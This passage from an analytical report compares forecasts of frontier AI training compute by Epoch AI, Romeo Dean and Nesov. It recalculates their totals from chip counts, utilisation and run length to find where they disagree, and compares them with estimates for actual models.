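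Errors in data can be correlated too, which reduces the uncertainty in growth rates. Epoch AI allows for errors of about 20% in Anthropic's reported cloud spending of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If the errors were independent, growth between the two years would be between 2.1x and 3.5x. But the same outlet reported both numbers, and it may well have repeated any counting mistake. Epoch AI assumes a correlation of 0.5, which narrows the range to between 2.3x and 3.3x.

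### Limits that don't multiply

A training run needs both power and chips, so whichever is scarcer limits its size. This is an exception to the 10% rule, because a 10% increase in chip production adds nothing to a run if the developer has no power for more chips.

Epoch AI calculated four such limits for 2030:

| Limit | Largest run it allows (80% range) | R |
|---|---|---|
| Power, using several sites | 2e28–2e30 FLOP | 100 |
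| Chip production | 1e29–5e30 FLOP | 50 |
| Training data | 6e28–2e32 FLOP | 3,300 |
| Communication delays | 3e30–1e32 FLOP | 33 |

Epoch AI estimates that chip supply would limit one run to between 20 and 400 million H100-equivalent GPUs. The middle estimate of 100 million is enough for 9e29 FLOP. If TSMC used all its most advanced production lines for GPUs, the limit would rise to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP.

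Data has by far the widest range, partly because a run's compute rises with the square of the amount of data. Epoch AI assumes that developers train on 20 tokens per parameter, so doubling the data also doubles the size of the model and quadruples the compute. Its estimate of the data available ranges from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, a factor of 50, which becomes a factor of 2,500 in compute. This uncertainty has little effect on the forecast because most of the range lies well above the limits from power and chips. It would matter only if data turned out to be near the low end and developers couldn't generate useful text with AI models.

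Communication delays matter even less. However many chips a developer has, each batch of data needs a minimum time to pass through the model's layers, and the batches must be processed one after another. Even the low estimate of the resulting limit is above the middle estimates of the limits set by power and chips.

Epoch AI's headline figure of 2e29 FLOP is at the middle of the range for power, on a logarithmic scale. If power limits the run to that size, the run would need only about 22 million of the 100 million H100e in the middle estimate for chips, assuming the same training length. The growth of chip output, which dominates the 2030 table, would then matter only if it were near the bottom of its range. However, data centres have expanded faster than Epoch AI expected in 2024, so chips may be the tighter limit.

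A forecaster who considers several limits should also expect a lower result than any one of them would give alone. Suppose power and chips each have a 50% chance of allowing a run of a certain size. If they are independent, the chance that both allow it is 25%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 33%.

### The 2025 update

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, halves the earlier figure for the largest run of 2030, to about 1e29 FLOP. This is a small change compared with ranges that span a factor of 50 or 100. The report extrapolates training compute growth of 4x to 5x a year and argues that no technical limit clearly prevents it. Epoch AI considers investment the largest uncertainty and expects the cluster for such a run to cost about $200 billion.

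The assumptions behind the figure changed more. In 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to become about three times as long by 2030. In its update, it expects most growth to come from more chips and mentions reports that leading runs have settled at around two months. This change in expected length probably explains why the estimated power rose from 6 to about 10 gigawatts even though the projected run uses less compute. The estimated power capacity per FLOP is now 3.3 times as high, close to what one would expect if runs no longer triple in length.

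If runs don't get longer, each one needs a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI says that a leading run uses about 2.5% of installed computing capacity while it lasts and that this capacity grows 2.3x a year. It also expects the largest models of 2030 to take 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. Over five years, installed capacity would grow only 64-fold, so one run would need

2.5% × 1,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 39%

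of the world's capacity, unless developers gain speed by switching to shorter numbers. That is about eight times the highest share in Dean's forecast.

The 39% depends heavily on how fast the fleet grows. If the fleet grew 2.6x a year, the rate Epoch AI's *Publications* list gives for the latest year, the run would need 21%. If the fleet kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, the run would need about 10%.

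The starting point matters just as much. A thousandfold increase leads to 1e29 FLOP only if the largest runs of 2025 used about 1e26, but Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4 is about 5e26. Reaching 1e29 FLOP from Grok 4 would take a 200-fold increase, and if capacity grows 2.3x a year, the run would need only 8% of the world's chips.

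## Recalculating a forecast to find the disagreement

Ranges show which inputs could separate two forecasts. To find out which ones actually do, a reader can recalculate both forecasts from the numbers their authors give:

1. List every input of each forecast, including those that appear only in a footnote or a chart caption.
2. Convert them to the same units and definitions: H100e at one precision, seconds, and the same stages of training.
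3. Multiply each author's inputs and compare the product with the total the author states.
4. Start from one forecast, replace its inputs with the other's one at a time, and record the ratio each time.

If a forecast's inputs don't reproduce its stated total, the reader has probably misread or missed one, and any ratios calculated from them will be wrong too. The match can't be exact, because forecasters round their figures. A stated total of 1e27 FLOP could mean anything up to 1.5e27, and 4e27 could mean anything from 3.5e27 to 4.5e27.

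Because the inputs are multiplied together, replacing one forecast's input with the other's changes the total by the same ratio in any order, and the product of these ratios equals the whole gap between the forecasts. This method doesn't work for a forecast that takes the smallest of several limits, as Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 does.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes an earlier factor-by-factor comparison, in which a critic named Crox checked two older forecasts of AI progress, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, against later data from Epoch AI. He compared yearly growth rates for spending, the price of computation and the length of training runs, and found that both forecasts had underestimated the growth of effective compute. Comparing only their predicted dates for advanced AI wouldn't have shown which assumptions were wrong.

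The recalculated totals and ratios below are this report's own, computed from the forecasters' published inputs. A month is 2.63 million seconds, and an H100e does 1e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

### The training runs in AI 2027

For each of Dean's five runs, the number of chips is the product of his world fleet, lab share and run share. His table of runs doesn't give the utilisation, so the recalculation is done with both values he uses elsewhere, 30% and 40%. Each period in the table includes both its first and last months.

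| Run | Chips | Months | Total at 30% | Total at 40% | Dean's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | 240,000 H100e | 8 | 1.5e27 | 2.0e27 | 1e27 |
| Agent-1 | 650,000 | 8 | 4.1e27 | 5.5e27 | 4e27 |
| Agent-2 | 1.9M | 12 | 1.8e28 | 2.4e28 | 2e28 |
| Agent-3 | 2.3M | 6 | 1.1e28 | 1.5e28 | 1e28 more |
| Agent-4 | 2.9M | 5 | 1.1e28 | 1.5e28 | 1e28 more |

At 30%, the last four totals are within 15% of Dean's. At 40%, all five exceed Dean's by 20% to 100%. Dean therefore probably used 30% for the runs.

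Calculating Agent-0's training compute from his yearly budgets gives about 1.5 times the figure he states. The budgets give the company 2.5e27 FLOP for 2024 and 1e28 for 2025, with 40% of each for training. If the company's compute grows 3.4x a year, as he assumes, training from October 2024 through May 2025 uses about 1.5e27 FLOP. The same method gives 2.0e28 FLOP for Agent-2, which matches his total.

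Both methods put Agent-0 almost exactly where rounding switches from 1e27 to 2e27, so Dean may have rounded down. Counting the run as seven months, from mid-October to mid-May, reduces its total to 1.3e27.

The rounding has a larger effect on growth rates. Dean's stated totals rise fourfold from Agent-0 to Agent-1. The midpoints of the two runs are nine months apart, which implies growth of more than 6x a year. The recalculated totals rise 2.7-fold, or about 3.7x a year, which is close to the 3.4x he assumes for the company's compute. His inputs are therefore a better basis for extending the forecast than the ratio between two rounded totals.

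### Nesov's projection

Nesov starts from the speed and cost of actual training systems. *Slowdown After 2028* describes three of them, the last still under construction when he wrote, and projects a fourth. The 2026 system is OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At 40% utilisation for 3.5 months, his systems give these totals:

| Year | Speed at 16 bits | Cost | Recalculated total | Nesov's total |
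|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.2e18 FLOP/s | not given | 2.7e25 | 2e25 |
| 2024 | 1e20 | $4–5 billion | 3.7e26 | 3e26 |
| 2026 | 1.1e21 | $22–28 billion | 4.1e27 | 4e27 |
| 2028 | 1.5e22 | $140 billion | 5.5e28 | 5e28 |

The largest mismatch is for GPT-4 in 2022, but it isn't a problem for the projection because his total for GPT-4 doesn't depend on an assumed length of 3.5 months.

Between 2022 and 2026, the speed of the systems rises about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year. Nesov splits the growth since 2024 into higher spending per system and a lower price for computing power. Spending per system rises 2.35x a year. The 2024 system cost about $45,000 per H100, including buildings and networking. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs about $4 million, which is $55,000 per chip or $22,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e). A dollar therefore buys about 1.42 times as much computing power each year as the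 year before.

Extending both rates by two years gives the 2028 system. At 1.42x a year, the price falls to about $11,000 per H100e, so $140 billion buys 12.7 million H100e, or 1.3e22 FLOP/s. Nesov's figure is slightly higher, at 1.5e22 FLOP/s, but training the model at 1.3e22 would still use 4.7e28 FLOP, which rounds to his 5e28.

Another two years of the same growth would require a system costing $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks this probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable and profitable by then. Once spending stops rising, training systems can grow only as fast as computing power gets cheaper, about 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth projected for 2022 to 2028 would then take more than 22 years, until about 2050.

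### The gap for 2026

Nesov's model of 2026 takes 4e27 FLOP and Dean's Agent-2, which trains from April 2026 to March 2027, takes 2e28. Replacing Nesov's inputs with Dean's one at a time gives:

| Input | Nesov | Dean | Ratio | Total after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 4.1e27 |
| Chips | 1.1M H100e | 1.9M H100e | 1.74 | 7.1e27 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 5.3e27 |
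| Length | 3.5 months | 12 months | 3.4 | 1.8e28 |

The three ratios multiply to 4.5. The stated totals differ by a factor of 5, and rounding accounts for the rest. The length of the run matters most. If Dean's run lasted 3.5 months, it would be only 1.3 times as large as Nesov's, because Dean's lower utilisation cancels much of the difference in chips.

Most of the difference in length comes from post-training, which Nesov leaves out. Pretraining takes the equivalent of 4.8 months of Agent-2's year. At Dean's separate utilisation figure for pretraining, 35%, it uses 8.5e27 FLOP, about twice Nesov's total. The gap may be even smaller, because Dean's budget reduces pretraining to 10% of training compute in the first quarter of 2027. With that reduction, pretraining uses about 6.5e27 FLOP, or 1.6 times Nesov's total.

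Once both forecasts count the same stage, they differ most in the number of chips. Dean's price of $20,000 per H100e in 2026 is close to Nesov's $22,000, even though Dean leaves out the building. Nesov limits the run to what fits at one particular site, while Dean gives it a share of all the chips the company can use, wherever they are. To supply enough chips for Agent-2, OpenAI would need Abilene and another site about three-quarters as large, with a fast enough connection between them.

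Forecasters who disagree about whether the largest run of 2026 takes 4e27 or 2e28 FLOP therefore disagree mostly about how to count post-training, and partly about whether a run can use more than one site. Evidence about chip factories or world supply would do little to settle the disagreement.

### The exchange on growth after 2028

The comments under *Slowdown After 2028* directly compare the two methods. The commenter who proposed a formula based on chip supply posts as romeo. He is almost certainly Romeo Dean, because he describes plot decisions in AI 2027 as one of its authors, and the growth factors he calls "my model" are the ones in Dean's forecast.

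If p is the cost of a training system per unit of chip area, Nesov's formula (spending × FLOP/s per dollar) and Dean's (FLOP/s per unit of area × area produced × share) are connected:

spending = p × area produced × share

FLOP/s per dollar = FLOP/s per unit of area ÷ p

Multiplying the two lines cancels p and leaves Dean's formula. The formulas therefore give the same result if the inputs are consistent, so any disagreement must come from the inputs.

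Dean's and Nesov's inputs agree closely for the years up to about 2028. Dean's growth factors multiply to 3.3x a year, which he rounds to 3.4x. Nesov's figure is 3.55x for 2022 to 2026, but his rates for cost and price since 2024 also multiply to 3.3x. Dean expects the leading company's spending on compute to grow 2.4x a year, and Nesov has the cost of a training system growing 2.35x a year.

For the years after 2028, they started out with different rates:

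| | Until about 2028 | After 2028, at first | After 2028, following the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov: spending × price-performance | 2.35 × 1.42 ≈ 3.3 | 1.0 × 1.4 = 1.4 | 1.1 × 1.4 ≈ 1.55 |
| Dean: production × efficiency × share | 1.65 × 1.35 × 1.5 ≈ 3.3 | 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.0 ≈ 1.56 | 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.0 ≈ 1.55 |

Dean expects growth to slow because AI chips will use up TSMC's spare capacity and the developer's share will stop rising. His 1.56x is lower than the 1.7x implied by his published forecast because in the comments he also expects chip efficiency to improve more slowly.

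Nesov describes his 1.4x as "3.7x slower" than the earlier 3.55x. This isn't the ratio of the two growth factors, which is 2.5, or of the percentages (255% and 40%), which is 6.4. It compares the logarithms:

ln 3.55 ÷ ln 1.4 = 1.267 ÷ 0.336 ≈ 3.8.

The time an increase takes is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the annual growth factor, so any given increase takes almost four times as long at 1.4x a year as at 3.55x. A tenfold increase takes 1.8 years at 3.55x and 6.8 years at 1.4x. At Dean's 1.56x it takes 5.2 years, about 2.8 times as long as at 3.55x, and the second 2,000-fold increase would be complete in 2045 rather than 2050.

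Dean first suspected chip makers' margins, which could shrink once spending levels off. Nesov answered with a cost breakdown for a site with 100,000 H100s. Servers cost about $34,000 per chip, networking about $10,000, and buildings, cooling and power about $5,000, for a total of $49,000. Even if 90% of the server price were profit, removing it would save only 62% of the total. The same money would then buy about 2.6 times as much computing power, which is less than three years of growth at 1.4x a year. If margins fell before 2029, the gain would come during the period of fast growth and make the later slowdown look sharper.

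Dean agreed that margins couldn't explain the whole difference. A price cut happens once, while the gap between 1.4x and 1.56x widens every year.

The connection between the formulas suggests that different spending assumptions better explain the disagreement. Dean estimates that chip production will grow 1.3x a year at a constant share. If spending stayed flat, as Nesov first assumed, the cost per unit of chip area would have to fall by 23% a year, reaching about a ninetieth of its starting value after 17 years. Nesov expects the cost to rise because wafers are becoming more complicated to make. Dean's production estimate is therefore plausible only if spending on chips rises each year. He suspected this and asked whether the assumption of flat spending was too low.

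Nesov then raised his estimate of spending, using the dot-com bubble as a guide. Around 2000, the largest investment projects cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest cloud companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI follows the same pattern, the biggest companies of 2050 will invest about $420 billion a year, three times $140 billion. A training system can take two years' worth of investment, so it could cost $840 billion, six times as much as the 2028 system. Over 22 years, that means spending grows almost 1.1x a year. With price-performance growing 1.4x a year, computing power grows about 1.55x a year, which Dean accepted as matching his own figure.

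Nesov thinks a bust in the early 2030s would interrupt the growth and bankrupt many AI companies, and that investment would then recover from a lower level. Both men were discussing a hypothetical future in which AI doesn't transform the economy before 2045, a scenario Nesov doesn't particularly expect.

He also rejected the idea behind Dean's formula. He wrote that one company's share of the world chip market is "more like a ratio of two unrelated numbers", as long as it isn't close to an extreme. The company's budget depends on its own revenue and investors, while world production depends on all buyers. This is a fair criticism of holding the share constant for 17 years, since nothing makes a company's spending grow at the same rate as the market.

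The share is still useful for checking a forecast that starts from money. If Nesov's trend continued to 2030, the $770 billion system would contain about 190 million H100e. Dean's growth rates imply a world fleet of roughly 670 million at the end of that year, so a single system would need almost 30% of it. This is several times the share of any run in Dean's table, and a developer would have trouble getting the chips even if it had the money.

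### What the agreement on 1.55x leaves open

The two versions of 1.55x still don't fit together in detail. Chip area grows 1.3x a year in Dean's version and spending 1.1x in Nesov's, so a dollar has to buy about 1.18x more chip area each year. After 17 years it would buy about 17 times as much. Nesov had said that the cost per unit of area probably wouldn't fall. If he is right about that and Dean is right that efficiency improves 1.2x a year, growth is

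1.1 × 1.2 ≈ 1.3x a year,

which is lower than either man's first estimate, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2055.

Dean later gave a more consistent breakdown of price-performance. He expects efficiency per unit of area to improve 1.25x a year through 2045 and the area a dollar buys to grow 1.1x a year, which together make about 1.4x. He gets the 1.1x by combining a one-time fourfold gain from Nvidia's shrinking margin with manufacturing savings of about 5% a year. Nesov replied that Nvidia's margin is only about 25% of the cost of a data centre. Removing all of it would give 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar, not four times. With that correction, Dean's method gives annual price-performance growth of about 1.33x. Nesov added that the rest of the data centre could also become cheaper relative to its computing power, and that nobody can derive the trend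 from such details so far ahead.

Another commenter questioned whether chips would keep improving at all, since progress has depended on rapidly growing research budgets, which will probably level off if spending on AI chips does. Nesov treats the 1.4x as a long-standing trend to start from and adjust, and accepts that the slowdown would be worse if the trend ended. Dean attributes most of the past 1.35x to denser transistors (1.25x a year) and a little to better design (1.1x), and expects density to improve more slowly.

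These differences matter little for forecasts of the next few years. Two years after spending levels off, growth of 1.56x a year gives only 24% more computing power than 1.4x. The date when fast growth stops matters much more, because one extra year at 3.55x instead of 1.4x makes the system 2.5 times as large.

Longer runs could also partly make up for slower growth in training systems. Nesov expects runs to last longer than 3.5 months once that growth slows and training methods change less. Extending a run from 3.5 months to a year would multiply a model's compute by 3.4, which is equivalent to almost four years of growth at 1.4x per year. Forecasting a run's compute after 2028 therefore requires an estimate of its length as well as the training system's speed.

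### Nesov's later figures

Nesov has since moved the slowdown forward. Continuing the trend would require a 5-gigawatt training system in 2028, but in the comments on *Slowdown After 2028* he already noted that too few companies were talking about building one. He thought 2 gigawatts more likely for 2028, with 5 gigawatts following between 2029 and 2031. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gives the same years for 5-gigawatt systems and forecasts that training compute will keep growing fairly quickly until then. A developer with such a system would spend at least $50 billion a year on training compute and about $100 billion on compute in total.

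If 5 gigawatts provide the 1.5e22 FLOP/s of his original 2028 system, 2 gigawatts provide 6e21 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation for 3.5 months, that gives 2.2e28 FLOP, less than half of his original total. His 2026 post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also gives 2e28 for 2028.

For 2026, the same post reduces his figure from 4e27 to 1.3e27 FLOP. The recalculation shows a larger change underneath:

| Input | 2025 post | 2026 post | Ratio |
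|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.1M H100e | 200,000 H100s | 0.18 |
| Precision | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2 |
| Length | 3.5 months | 3 months | 0.86 |
| Total | 4.1e27 | 1.3e27 | 0.31 |

The total fell to about a third, but the number of chips fell to less than a fifth. The switch to 8-bit numbers offset part of the drop in chips. Some of the difference between the totals may come from dates. The earlier figure is for a model trained on 2026 hardware, while a model released in 2026 may have trained on chips from the year before. A reader who treats the two totals as forecasts of the same thing would overestimate how much Nesov changed his mind.

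His method has also moved closer to Dean's. In the 2026 post he considers a whole company's power, and guesses that OpenAI could have more than 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 10 a year later. He then asks how much of that power will go to serving customers, which leaves less for pretraining. This amounts to multiplying a developer's fleet by a run share, though he still doesn't need the developer's share of the world market.

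### Forecast runs and actual runs

Dean's forecasts of the world fleet in 2025 and of the leading company's fleet were both close to the outcome. The training runs he forecast have been harder to find. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, concludes that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it stresses that its uncertainty is extremely wide because developers reveal so little.

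In AI 2027, the leading company's public model in late 2025 is Agent-0, trained with 1e27 FLOP, and by February 2026 the company has finished training Agent-1 with 4e27. Nesov puts GPT-4.5's pretraining at possibly 3e26. The highest published estimate for a known model is about 5e26, for Grok 4, which is an eighth of Agent-1's compute. *Checking in on AI-2027*, another review of the scenario, notes that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 but still calls the Agent-0 prediction increasingly plausible, partly because OpenAI seemed to have a more capable model in development. A more capable model is weak evidence of a larger training run, since GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 despite using less compute.

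A low run share could explain the gap, but so could a short run. Suppose that OpenAI's largest run in the Agent-1 period took 5e26 FLOP, like Grok 4. Dean expected the company to have 1.6 million H100e at that time, which was about right. At his utilisation of 30%, the possible combinations are:

| Length of the run | Chips needed | Run share |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months, as in Dean's forecast | 79,000 H100e | 5% |
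| 3 months | 210,000 | 13% |
| 2 months | 320,000 | 20% |
| 1 month | 630,000 | 39% |

If Dean was right about the run's length, his run share of 40% was eight times too high. At the other extreme, his share was right and the run lasted only a month. Combinations in between are more plausible. A three-month run would have had the same share as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, and a two-month run would fit reports that leading runs now last about that long. For a three-month run, length and run share each account for about half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

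If much of the run was RL and utilisation averaged only 15%, every run share in the table would double, and a two-month run would have used 39% of the fleet. Dean's run share could then be correct, and the whole difference could come from run length and utilisation.

Some independent evidence suggests that the run share fell. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI's largest run stayed about the same size, its run share must have fallen. But the AI Futures Project's evidence that the largest run stayed about the same size is partly a guess by outsiders that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all continue the same pretrained model. A large run that OpenAI abandoned or kept for internal use wouldn't show up in this evidence.

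There is even less evidence for 2026, because developers haven't published the training compute of their largest closed models. Nesov's 1.3e27 FLOP is a guess about models whose size outsiders can't confirm. It is a third of Agent-1's total but covers only pretraining. If post-training used as much compute again, the combined figure would be about two-thirds of Agent-1's. In the scenario, Agent-2 isn't finished until March 2027, so the forecast for it can't be tested yet.

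Publishing chip-hours, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, would remove the uncertainty about utilisation if the developer also published the FLOP. It wouldn't separate run share from length, because the same chip-hours can come from many chips running for a short time or fewer running for longer. Forecasters could separate the two if the developer also gave the dates of the run or the size of the cluster.

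### Equal totals from different inputs

Suppose a developer did reveal that its largest run took 4e27 FLOP. Both forecasts would seem correct, because this is Dean's total for Agent-1 and also Nesov's original total for 2026. But they reach it from different inputs:

| Input | Nesov, 2026 | Dean, Agent-1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.1M H100e | 650,000 H100e | 0.59 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
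| Length | 3.5 months | 8 months | 2.3 |
| Total | 4.1e27 | 4.1e27 | 1.0 |

Dean's run has fewer chips and lower utilisation than Nesov's, but it lasts longer, which makes up for both almost exactly. The two forecasts would stop agreeing as soon as one input became known. If the developer had trained for six months, for example, Dean's chips and utilisation would give 3.1e27 FLOP and Nesov's would give 6.9e27, more than twice as much.

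The two runs also cover different stages. Half of Dean's training budget for 2025 goes to post-training, so if utilisation is uniform, Agent-1's pretraining takes about 2e27 FLOP, half of Nesov's figure. The two forecasts therefore imply different amounts of pretraining text, even though their compute totals match. Because compute rises with the square of the data, Agent-1 needs about 70% as much text as Nesov's run.

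Errors that cancel in one year usually don't cancel in the next. If the two errors in Dean's fleet forecast for 2025 had continued, his low growth rate would have outweighed his high starting point within another year, and the forecast would have been much too low.
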